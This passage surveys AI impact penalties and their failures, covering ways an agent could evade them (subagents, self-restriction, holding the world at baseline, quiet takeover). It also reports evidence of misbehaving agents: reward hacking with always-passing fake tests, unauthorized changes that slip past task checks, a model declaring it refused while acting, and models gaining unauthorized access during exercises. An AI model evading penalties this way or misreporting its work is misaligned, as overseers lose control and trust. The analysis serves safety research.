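*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied a more ordinary case, in which language-model agents do one another favours that can harm an absent team. Among what the paper calls trap favours, 43.9% harmed the absent team. An explicit penalty for this harm reduced the figure to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Tracking the absent team helped, but someone first had to identify that team as worth tracking.

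### Handing the work to a subagent

Attainable utility preservation, a method from Turner and colleagues, penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve auxiliary goals. Armstrong argued in 2020 that the agent could avoid the penalty by building a second agent, which he calls a subagent. His post *Appendix* has the clearest example.

A robot earns a reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Every three squares, the corridor has an alcove with a glowing square that permanently gives any robot that reaches it the power to teleport. The designers don't want the robot to gain this power, so they give it the auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach, and they penalize changes in its ability to do so.

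If the robot is k moves from a glowing square, the auxiliary goal is worth γ^(k+1) to it, where a reward is multiplied by γ for each turn of delay. If γ is 0.9, the goal is worth 0.729 from two moves away and 0.81 from one, so stepping closer has an impact of 0.081. With a high enough penalty weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from a glowing square, as its designers intended.

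Armstrong then lets the robot build a subagent from nearby materials. The robot stays two moves from a glowing square while it works, so its ability to reach the red button doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is built, the robot does nothing, as the stepwise baseline assumes, so the penalty stays at zero. Meanwhile, the subagent walks to a glowing square, teleports to the blue button and collects the reward. The plan is worthwhile if walking to the blue button would take at least three turns longer than building the subagent.

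The penalty does not count the subagent's new power, because it tracks only what the first robot could achieve. Turner agreed in a comment that an agent could make the formal measure of its power differ from its actual power. He called this the main open problem in impact measurement, but thought a clean definition of an agent's own power was probably possible.

For this to work, the first robot has to give up some control. If it could order the subagent to carry it to the red button, it could reach the button more easily and would incur a penalty. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong explains how to program the subagent to avoid this. If the first robot ever pursues the auxiliary goal, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the goal's value unchanged. Otherwise, the subagent acts freely. The first robot never pursues the auxiliary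 goal, but the penalty is based on what would happen if it did.

Some penalties are harder to evade with subagents. Armstrong finds that when the baseline is a world in which the first robot never acted, subagents let an agent gain more power than the penalty should allow, but not lose more. A robot that gave its legs to a subagent could no longer reach the red button itself, so it would be penalized for the loss. This favours relative reachability, which penalizes lost options, over attainable utility preservation, which is also meant to prevent gains in power. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of world variables also works with this baseline, since a change in the air pressure in Dhaka counts whichever machine causes it. With a stepwise baseline, all three penalties fail once the first robot stops acting.

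Including the subagent's abilities in the penalty would require a definition of a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolled in the right direction could also press the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn. An agent can also evade a penalty on what it could do without using a second object, by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that disables its own ability to turn can walk past a forbidden square without ever gaining the ability to step onto it.

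Armstrong built these examples by hand in tiny worlds with one auxiliary goal. A penalty with many auxiliary goals would place many more constraints on the subagent, but he replies that a capable agent would also have many more ways to satisfy them, and that the subagent only has to reduce the penalty. Turner later proposed measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own task instead of auxiliary goals. This closes several gaps, but Armstrong answered that an agent could still build a subagent and then avoid all further penalties by doing nothing.

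### When atoms turn out to be quarks

Suppose an impact measure adds up how far every atom moves compared with a world in which the AI does nothing. In an example from *low impact*, the AI then adopts a new theory of physics in which the basic objects are quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. If the AI's new world model contains no atoms, the measure no longer tracks any feature of the world. The total is zero for every plan, so the AI acts as if it had no penalty.

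A better world model can also push the measure to its maximum. Suppose the penalty depends on how many things an action affects. During training, the AI has a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things. Later, it learns that every movement has a tiny gravitational effect on everything it can reach. All its actions then count as having the same enormous impact, and the penalty can no longer distinguish between them. In both cases the AI may behave well during testing, and by the time the penalty fails, it may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

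*Low impact* considers a measure of distance that would work whether the AI thinks in terms of atoms, quantum fields or chess moves, but notes that defining one already looks far from simple. Armstrong and Levinstein have a related concern about their own measure, R, which the AI calculates using its own probability estimates. R could change if the AI changes how it makes those estimates or how it processes the information behind them. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact should preserve that commitment when it modifies itself.

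An AI that altered its estimates to lower the penalty would be tampering with the measurement. Naiff and Goel assume that the agent does not cheat itself in this way. Discovering quarks involves no cheating, since the AI has only learned something true about the world.

### Why the gaps are hard to close

In most of these cases, the penalty is nearly the same for two outcomes that people would judge very differently, so the task reward determines which one the agent chooses. Tracking more features would reveal the gas and might reveal the buried canister. It would not help with the flooded valley or the dangerous drug design, where the measure already tracks enough features but the comparison is flawed.

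Many of the gaps come from design choices that solve another problem. Designers use totals and coarse features because tracking individual molecules would overwhelm the penalty, and they exempt messages because the AI would otherwise be useless. Comparing each action with doing nothing stops the agent from undoing its own good work, but it also lets the robot with a subagent escape the penalty by standing still. Closing a gap therefore often brings back the problem that the design choice solved. The poisoned town is a partial exception. Adding up small changes in risk catches the poison and still ignores weather that nobody can predict, but this works only if the agent knows that the waste is poisonous.

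## Evidence from trained AI systems

Most of the examples so far are thought experiments or small calculations. The closest thing to an impact penalty in wide use is a term that developers add when they train language models. It penalizes a model for changing its outputs, but any serious harm would come from the effects of those outputs. How this penalty has worked in practice therefore gives some idea of what happens when a penalty doesn't measure the variables where the damage occurs.

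### A penalty on output probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to write replies that score well. The reward model makes mistakes, and hard optimization tends to exploit them. Developers therefore usually train the language model to maximize

E[U(π)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

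Here U is the reward model's score, π is the language model in training, and π₀ is a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities P has moved from another set Q:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The objective has the same form as U = u − μR. The weight β corresponds to μ, the reference model is the baseline, and the tracked features are the probabilities of different outputs. The penalty does not depend on what happens when a person reads an output or a computer runs it.

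*GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, gives a formula that makes this plain. Under the best possible policy p* for this objective, two outputs x¹ and x² have the probability ratio

p*(x¹) / p*(x²) = [π₀(x¹) / π₀(x²)] · exp((U(x¹) − U(x²)) / β)

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability after training depends only on their rewards. Suppose a coding agent could run either of two equally likely commands, and the one that scores 0.5 points higher also wipes the backups. If β is 0.1, that command becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other.

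The penalty also adds up over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models that train on questions without known answers and earn reward for agreeing with the most common answer among their own attempts. Changing the whole chain of reasoning adds to the penalty at every token, but the reward depends only on the final answer, which takes only a handful of tokens. The objective therefore favours leaving 500 tokens of reasoning almost unchanged and shifting the last five, which contain the answer.

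### How small changes in actions become large changes in outcomes

Unlike a chat model, which writes one reply and stops, an agent acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A small change in its behavior can therefore leave it in quite different circumstances.

A hypothetical insulin pump decides 1,000 times whether to give a small dose. The reference policy doses half the time, so it gives about 500 doses and has less than a 0.1% chance of giving 450 or fewer. A new policy that doses 45% of the time gives about 450. The KL divergence between the policies is only 0.005 per decision, but the patient gets a total amount of insulin that the reference policy would almost never give.

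One changed decision can have the same effect. Suppose a file-management agent has a 1,000-step job, and at one step the reference policy deletes a folder 1% of the time. A new policy that always deletes it adds log(100), or about 4.6, to the divergence at that step. This again averages about 0.005 per step over the job.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested whether a penalty on the situations an agent reaches works better than a penalty on its action probabilities. They used an occupancy measure, which records how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps. They trained agents on a flawed proxy reward in five settings and scored them on a separate true reward:

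- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
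- In a small gridworld, a robot had to water tomatoes but also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant appeared to be watered.
- In RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the truth.

The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in the first four settings. Each figure for a trained agent is the median of five runs. For agents trained with a penalty, the figure is for the best penalty weight tried. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

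| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

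The penalty on actions prevented the disasters in the first row, but for glucose and the pandemic the trained agent was almost no better than the reference policy. An agent whose dosing habits stayed close to the reference could still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range, and a penalty weight high enough to stop the drift left the agent little room to improve on the reference. With the penalty on states and actions, the agent achieved most of the available improvement for glucose and a small part of it for the pandemic.

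The χ² (chi-squared) divergence penalizes large departures from the reference policy more heavily than KL does. If an agent visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, each visit adds about 7 to the KL divergence and about 1,000 to the χ² divergence. In RLHF, each episode ends after one reply, so penalizing differences in actions is equivalent to penalizing differences in the states visited. There, the model trained with a χ² penalty scored 16.94, slightly better than the 16.81 with a KL penalty. The reference model scored 16.37, and the model trained without a penalty scored 9.16.

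These results flatter every penalty somewhat, because choosing the best weight requires the true reward, which a designer would not have. But Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee:

ΔR / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · (ΔR̃ / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²))

ΔR and ΔR̃ are the agent's gains over the reference policy in true and proxy reward. The two σ terms are the standard deviations of those rewards under the reference policy, and r is their correlation under the same policy. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 standard deviations and χ² is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16 instead, the lower bound is −0.5 standard deviations, so the true reward may fall. The paper also shows that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide such a guarantee in general.

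The theorem assumes that the true reward is a function of the same states and actions as the penalty. If the state description omits a river, the guarantee does not cover damage to it, however well the penalty controls other effects.

A penalty on states can also fail when it measures the right variables. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examines whether any penalty weight λ makes an improved policy score above both the safe starting policy and a policy that exploits the reward. In an invented example, the starting policy earns 10, the improved one earns 12 at a distance of 4, and the exploit earns 20 at a distance of 6. The improved policy beats the starting policy only if λ is below 0.5 and beats the exploit only if λ is above 4, so no weight works. The paper's experiments had the same problem. In two gridworlds with a KL penalty, no weight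 worked in any of the ten runs for either type of policy compared. In another, some weight worked in every run for one type of policy and in half the runs for the other.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already found that a KL penalty can fail even as the divergence shrinks to zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The result concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, a variable X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0.

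Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q, any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution P has a mean above M and a divergence D_KL(P ‖ Q) below ε. The proof makes a few extreme values slightly more common. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a certain reply a score of 1,000,000, and the reference model writes that reply once in a trillion attempts. A model that writes it once in 100,000 attempts raises its average score by 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015. With still rarer replies and still larger scores, the same gain requires even less divergence.

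The trick stops working if the tail is light. Suppose a reply with score x has probability e^(−x), so a score of 1,000,000 is extremely rare. Writing such a reply once in 100,000 attempts still raises the average by 10, but the divergence is now also about 10.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models that write one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed and the true value of the text is not, the average reward can grow without limit while the average true value ends up no higher than the reference model's. This mostly describes wasted training, but the theorem doesn't limit how low the average true value can fall, so it does not rule out rare outputs that do great harm. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, optimizing with a weak enough KL penalty can raise the average true value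 to any desired level.

Capping the reward for each output prevents the failure, which is another reason to bound the task score. Capping only the average reward doesn't prevent it, because a model can reach the cap with a few rare outputs that earn extremely high rewards and otherwise stay close to the reference model.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. The researchers used the models to score 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 texts from a chat model, then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Outputting the best string 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. They tested only two small or medium-sized open models and think future rewards could have heavier tails, since many real-world quantities do.

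### Newer results on the same penalty

In 2026 several groups looked for something better than a KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics, with another language model as the judge (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Without a penalty, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% as the model learned to fool the judge. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization, which favours solutions where the reward changes little when the model changes slightly.

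The KL penalty can also reduce performance when the reward is reliable. When a fixed rule checked the answers, a smaller model scored 52.1% without a penalty, 44.2% with a KL penalty and 56.2% with gradient regularization. According to Ackermann and colleagues, some recent training pipelines with rule-based rewards have dropped the KL penalty. They warn that their own method, gradient regularization, might favour a flat region where the reward is wrong, and so cause the exploitation it is meant to prevent.

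*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a similar drawback in coding. Without regularization, up to 49.8% of responses paired a wrong solution with a fake test function that always passed. Raising the weight on the KL penalty reduced the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the penalty mainly stopped the model from learning. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the directions in which training can change a model's parameters, which delayed the use of shortcuts on mathematical problems.

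These methods make it harder for a model to exploit a flawed score, but none of them measures effects outside the model's output. They would not distinguish between two commands that are equally likely and score equally well, even if the commands affected the backups differently.

### Damage that a task score misses

Damage outside the tracked variables is easier to measure when agents edit files and databases, because researchers can compare the whole system before and after a run. A check on task success resembles an impact measure with a very short list of features, since it covers only the entries the user asked about. The agents in the following tests were not under an impact penalty, so the tests show how much damage a short list can miss, but not whether a penalty would lead agents to cause such damage.

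The clearest case is a task in Khurdi's *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), in which an agent has to stop and wait for a review board before making a change to a company's systems. The environment's checker checks only whether the agent reopened a certain incident and whether the status of the change is still what it should be. Khurdi compared the full database before and after each run and found 58 cases of damage in the released data. The checker failed all 37 cases in which the agent had altered the status, but passed all 21 in which it had altered something else, such as the description or the implementation plan.

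The share of damaging runs that the checker passed depended on the models. It passed 18 of 20 from the three models Khurdi held out for the final test, and 19 of 39 across the seven models whose results he reports for this task.

Khurdi's own severity score also has a gap, because it counts only the worst single change in a run and ignores the number of changes. One agent reassigned 189 customer cases that it should not have touched, and the run still counted as low severity because reassigning one case is minor.

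Testing agents and adding whatever they damage to the list would be slow, because no task in Khurdi's data went wrong on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on the review-board task in 5 of 32 runs, so a single trial would miss the problem 84% of the time. The agent's own account would not be a safe substitute for testing, since one Llama model made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while declaring that it had refused.

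By a similar calculation, the goal check for the office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* passed about three-quarters of the runs that included an unauthorized change. This is partly because it passed every run on the ambiguous tasks by default. On the unambiguous tasks, the figures imply that it passed about 42% of the runs with an unauthorized change. A high success rate also doesn't mean that a model is careful. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

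*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for coding agents. In one task, an agent had to write a script that appended one file to another, renumbered the lines, and was safe to run twice. The agent made it safe to rerun by having it empty the source file. Leading agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks on average, but in 58.2% of runs the agent completed the task and also did the harm the researchers were looking for. At least 92% of the harmful runs therefore passed the task check, even if every failed run was also harmful.

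Those numbers are weak evidence of how often agents do harm in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept rewording each task until an agent completed it and did harm, then selected the best examples. They did this with weaker models than the ones they later tested, so the results show that the traps carry over to stronger agents, but not how often users set such traps by accident. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gives a rate for tasks that nobody designed as traps. When the task was only to look something up, and so gave agents little reason to write anything, one kind of agent sent an unrequested change in 9 of 465 tasks (1.9%) and another in 2 of 466 (0.4%).

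An agent seems much more likely to stay within its task when its prompt states what it may touch. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code went beyond its task in none of their scenarios when the prompt stated the authorized scope, and in 17.1% of them when they removed that statement. They take this as a warning about benchmarks, since an agent that is told the boundaries doesn't have to infer them. The result also suggests that agents may protect the things a prompt lists and still be careless with things it doesn't.

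### Two accounts from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were willing to do harm in pursuit of the task.

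The first problem resembles an effect that the measure tracks but the agent estimates wrongly. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation expects to harm no one, so a penalty based on its own predictions would be low. One model kept calling its surroundings simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Clearer evidence did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. There are weak signs that its stated belief did not match its internal state, so a mistaken estimate may not be the whole explanation. Another model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was within the scope of the exercise. Better predictions would not have helped, because the model already knew that it was affecting a real company.

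Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes behaviour that the company judged much less severe than in the earlier incidents, with minimal real-world impact. In some cases, Claude found a way round a restriction on what it could reach, which fits the pattern of the nearest unblocked strategy.

Neither account describes a test of an impact penalty. The September incidents are relevant to what an agent predicts and whether it cares, and the October incidents are relevant to how agents respond to a prohibition with gaps.

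### An experiment that would settle more

None of these experiments removes one feature from an impact penalty and measures the resulting damage. The SafeLife comparison between a trained network and a random projection came fairly close, but it replaced the whole state description.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared a penalty on states and actions with one on states alone. In the traffic simulator, leaving out the actions made the χ² penalty much less useful, lowering the true reward from −1.15 to −2.18. With KL, the median barely changed, but the standard deviation across the five runs rose from 0.06 to 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. In the pandemic simulator, leaving out the actions improved the results with both divergences. Tracking less can therefore help or hurt, but this is only indirect evidence about impact measures, because an agent's actions are not a feature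 of the world like a river's temperature, and these penalties measure departures from a reference policy's behaviour.

Researchers could test this directly by training agents on the same task with and without one feature in the penalty, at several penalty weights, and measuring damage to that feature separately. Damage to the omitted feature could increase with the penalty weight, as in the cooling example. If it decreased instead, the penalty on the remaining features would also be protecting the omitted one.

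## Whether tracking billions of variables would be enough

If a penalty fails because it omits a river, its designers can add the river to the variables it tracks, along with the local wells, the sewers and anything else they think of. Armstrong and Levinstein take this approach much further in their "twenty billion questions" proposal. They suggest tracking variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotational speed of Io, one of Jupiter's moons.

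The variables serve as tripwires for drastic actions, so they can include things few people care about, such as how fast Io rotates. An AI that covered the Earth in factories would change the air pressure in Dhaka as a by-product, so the penalty would be high even if no designer had thought of factories. The list can leave out the river, which a list of everything people value would have to include, as long as something on it changes whenever the AI does something drastic.

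The proposal uses the impact measure

R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

As before, R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any cell, and a cell is one combination of values of the variables. For a penalty on R to prevent a catastrophe, four things have to be true:

1. An AI cannot gain great power without disturbing many ordinary facts.
2. A long and varied list will include some of the facts it disturbs.
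3. No harmful plan can keep every listed variable close to where it would have been without the AI.
4. The AI estimates its own impact accurately.

Armstrong and Levinstein expect evasion to become harder "fairly rapidly" as the list of variables grows, because a harmful plan has to satisfy every constraint at once. To see why they might be right, suppose each variable independently has a 1% chance of exposing any given harmful plan. A list of 1,000 variables would then miss about 0.004% of harmful plans, so an AI that considered a billion of them would find about 43,000 that escape. With 10,000 variables, it would almost certainly find none.

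But the variables may all miss the same effects. If 1% of the billion plans do all their damage underground, and no tracked variable depends on what happens there, the measure will miss the damage from those 10 million plans, however many surface measurements the designers add. The variety of the variables therefore matters more than their number, but it is harder to check because designers don't know what they have overlooked.

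### Catastrophes and smaller disasters

An AI that took over the world would probably change many ordinary variables. It would need energy, materials and computers, and getting them would change prices and traffic and light up places that are usually dark. Naiff and Goel add that a variable can be useful even if nobody cares about it, as long as a large change in it goes with a change in something people do care about. For example, people would call the disappearance of the Moon high impact because of its knock-on effects, even if they didn't care about the Moon itself.

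Some variables are unsuitable because they are too closely tied to whether the AI is on. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity consumption, which would register an impact even if the AI behaved perfectly. They would accept the consumption of a whole county if normal variation hides the AI's share. That variation can also hide harmful activity. If a county's consumption varies by 50 megawatts for other reasons, an AI that draws one extra megawatt to do something terrible will hardly affect the probability of any reading.

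The argument is also about power, and an agent can do serious damage without much of it. The agent that warmed the river only had to control a few pipes, and the fish could die without changing any global figure by more than its normal daily variation. A deadly virus might also start with very little equipment, but an epidemic would eventually change almost everything on the list, so an AI that predicted the epidemic would receive a high penalty for releasing the virus. The proposal therefore suits the global catastrophes Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind better than local ones. It would do almost nothing to stop an office agent from sending an email without permission.

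### Information that survives a long journey

Billions of variables might capture much of what matters, even though the world contains far more facts than that. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives a reason to think so in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but about six numbers can summarize its position, plus a few more for the lid, and someone across the room doesn't need to know how each molecule is vibrating.

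Wentworth proved the telephone theorem for worlds like ours, where things directly affect only what is near them. According to the theorem, information matters at a great distance only if it arrives almost perfectly intact, and noise wipes out the rest. Under the stronger natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of mind would come to use the same summaries of the world. These would mostly be the concepts people already have, and they would come mostly from the information that survives.

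Wentworth also applies this to impact. People care about changes to large objects, not air molecules, so a robust definition of abstraction should lead to a robust definition of impact. If the hypothesis is true, designers might catch most of the distant effects by tracking a limited set of summaries.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give an exact version of part of this idea. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them using different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

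- **Mediation:** once someone knows its value, the observations carry no further information about one another.
- **Redundancy:** each observation is enough on its own to determine its value.

In a gas at equilibrium, for example, two well-separated portions have the same temperature, so it can be measured from either one. Once someone knows the temperature, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about the other.

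Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's variable is a natural latent, a second agent can always calculate its value from the second agent's own hidden variable, as long as that hidden variable meets the mediation condition. No weaker condition guarantees this. The result could help with the AI that stopped believing in atoms, because if its penalty used natural latents, the AI could still calculate them after adopting a new theory. But the theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions about the observations, and an advanced AI may well predict better than its designers.

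Natural latents do not always exist, even approximately. An exact one must be fully determined by each observation alone and account for everything the observations have in common. Two sisters' heights are related but don't meet this condition, because neither height determines exactly what the sisters share.

The telephone theorem also describes only what happens in the limit as information travels further, so a designer cannot use it to work out how many variables an impact measure should track within, say, ten kilometres of a factory. Much serious harm is local, and a poisoned village may leave hardly any trace on another continent. Some of the information that does survive over long distances is very detailed. On AXRP, Wentworth and the host discuss a house that beams out *The Simpsons* in one direction, so that the whole episode survives along the beam and almost nowhere else. An AI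 could send instructions to an accomplice in the same way. Tracking temperatures and prices would not reveal the message, though it might reveal what the accomplice did next.

A summary that works today may also fail after an AI rearranges the world. Temperature describes a gas well when the gas is in equilibrium. If an AI sorted the fast molecules from the slow ones, a single temperature would no longer describe the gas well. Designers who listed only today's natural summaries would miss any new ones that the AI's actions made important.

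### A flaw in the formula

Even with well-chosen variables, R can give the wrong answer. The following example is not from Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose the tracked variables are n coins that are fair and independent when the AI is off. With two coins, each of the four patterns has probability 1/4. If the AI forces the first coin to land heads, the two patterns that start with heads each rise to 1/2 and the other two fall to 0. Every pattern's probability has changed by 1/4, so R is 1/4.

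With n coins, each pattern starts with a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and changes by 2⁻ⁿ, so R = 2⁻ⁿ. R is about 0.001 for 10 coins and 8 × 10⁻³¹ for 100. Each extra coin on the list halves the penalty, even though the AI does the same thing.

Total variation distance, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, avoids this. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the cells. Here there are 2ⁿ cells and each changes by 2⁻ⁿ, so the distance is 1/2 for any number of coins. The next table compares the two measures when the AI forces more of the coins.

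| Coins forced to land heads, out of 100 | R | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.999 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Almost 1 |
| 99 | 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| 100 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

R becomes large only when the AI controls nearly everything. Although Armstrong and Levinstein want a penalty with no upper limit, this R can never exceed 1. If the task score also has a maximum of 1, a penalty weight μ of 2 is enough to make complete control worse than doing nothing. With the same weight, the penalty for controlling half the coins is less than a trillionth of a point.

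Fair coins are an extreme case because nobody can predict them. If every variable were certain to have a particular value without the AI, changing one would give an R of 1. But a long list of variables can reduce R even if each is quite predictable. Suppose 1,000 independent variables each have a 99% chance of taking their usual value. Forcing one to take an unusual value gives an R of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

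The flaw is in the formula, not in the idea of tracking many variables, so a different measure, such as total variation distance, might fix it. Total variation distance would also detect the poisoning of the town, where about 11,000 people die in a year instead of about 10,000, give or take a few hundred in each case. The two ranges hardly overlap, so the distance is close to 1.

However, total variation distance can approach its maximum of 1 too easily. Suppose an AI's ordinary work raises the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.501 on each of a million coins. The distance is already about 0.68. With a billion coins, it is so close to 1 that this AI gets practically the same penalty as one that controls every coin.

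Adding up the change in each coin's probability separately would distinguish between these two AIs. With a billion coins, the total would be 1 million for the AI that nudges them slightly and 500 million for the AI that controls them completely. But forcing a single coin would add only 0.5 to a total of about a million. If that coin stood for something terrible, the penalty would hardly discourage the AI from forcing it.

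Naiff and Goel instead define the measure as the expected value of the largest difference in any single feature. When the features are coin flips, the result depends on how the designer pairs the worlds with and without the AI. If the coins are flipped independently in each world, at least one of 100 coins will almost certainly differ even if the AI does nothing, so every plan has an impact of almost 1. If each coin lands the same way in both worlds unless the AI interferes, doing nothing has an impact of 0 and forcing one coin has an impact of 0.5. The second pairing works well for any number of coins, but someone must decide which chance events would have happened anyway.

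### Irrelevant variables and the search for a safe weight

A longer list also picks up more changes that nobody minds. A working computer warms the air around it, and people who use an AI's results will change their plans a little. If the penalty adds up all such changes, useful work receives a large penalty too.

In a made-up example, a useful plan has a task reward of 0.9 and an impact of 1, while a harmful plan has a reward of 1.0 and an impact of 11. The agent prefers the useful plan to the harmful one if

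0.9 − μ > 1.0 − 11μ

which is true when μ is above 0.01. It prefers the useful plan to doing nothing when μ is below 0.9. Any weight between 0.01 and 0.9 is therefore safe.

If the designers add variables that don't matter and that change equally under both plans, each plan's impact goes up by the same amount, c. The lower limit stays at 0.01, because it depends on the difference between the two plans, but the upper limit falls to 0.9/(1 + c).

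| Irrelevant impact added to both plans (c) | Weights at which the agent chooses the useful plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 to 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| 49 | 0.01 to 0.018 |
| 89 or more | None |

Once c reaches 89, the agent carries out the harmful plan at low weights and does nothing at high ones. Adding variables can still help if some of them track the harm. If the new variables also raised the harmful plan's impact by an extra 90, the lower limit on the weight would fall to 0.001, and a safe range would remain until c reached 899. The value of each addition therefore depends on how much it adds to the harmful plan's impact compared with the useful one's.

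Armstrong and Levinstein also doubt that a safe weight always exists. If the AI could predict how people would react to its work, every useful action might have a large impact, and the AI would have to choose between having a large impact and doing nothing. They suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box, mainly so that people can't see whether it is on. The box would reduce the impact of the AI's existence, but people would still notice its work.

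Even if a safe range exists, Naiff and Goel warn that it may be unstable. Operators may not notice that they have left it, because the AI can foresee long-term effects that they can't. Naiff and Goel consider it an open problem whether a penalty can be a satisfactory constraint, even when the impact measure is correct. A penalty can also hinder useful work, even when it targets one known harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, the penalty that protected absent teams also made the agents asking for favours less successful.

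An impact measure with no upper limit can paralyse an agent in another way. *Low impact* describes a proposed penalty containing a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable worlds. An agent with that penalty would spend all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. For instance, a one-in-a-trillion chance of an impact of 10¹⁵ adds 1,000 to the expected impact. If the penalty has a weight of 1, this would far exceed any task reward between 0 and 1.

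### Holding the world to its old course

An AI can reduce its measured impact by doing less or by cancelling out its effects. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the penalty to stop an AI before it is powerful enough to set the variables itself. Yudkowsky objects in *low impact* that the penalty can give the AI a reason to seek control. The AI might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would otherwise have been. It might also edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing.

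Irrelevant variables strengthen this incentive. In the example above, the useful plan has an impact of 50 when c is 49. Suppose the harmful plan now includes seizing control of the irrelevant variables and returning them to their baseline values, so that its impact stays at 11. The harmful plan then has a higher reward and a lower impact than the useful plan, so the agent prefers it to the useful plan at every weight μ. The agent does nothing only when μ is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

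This objection is weaker if the AI incurs no penalty for doing nothing. When the task score cannot exceed 1, the AI gains from seizing control only if the whole plan has an impact below 1/μ. An AI that needed a vast industry to control the weather would probably disturb many tracked variables while building it. Designers can also track the variables at every moment instead of only at the end, so that a disturbance in March still counts if everything is back to normal by June.

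Tracking billions of variables works best against an AI that has to build up its power visibly. An AI that could quietly take over existing computers, or persuade the people who run them, might gain power while disturbing far fewer variables.

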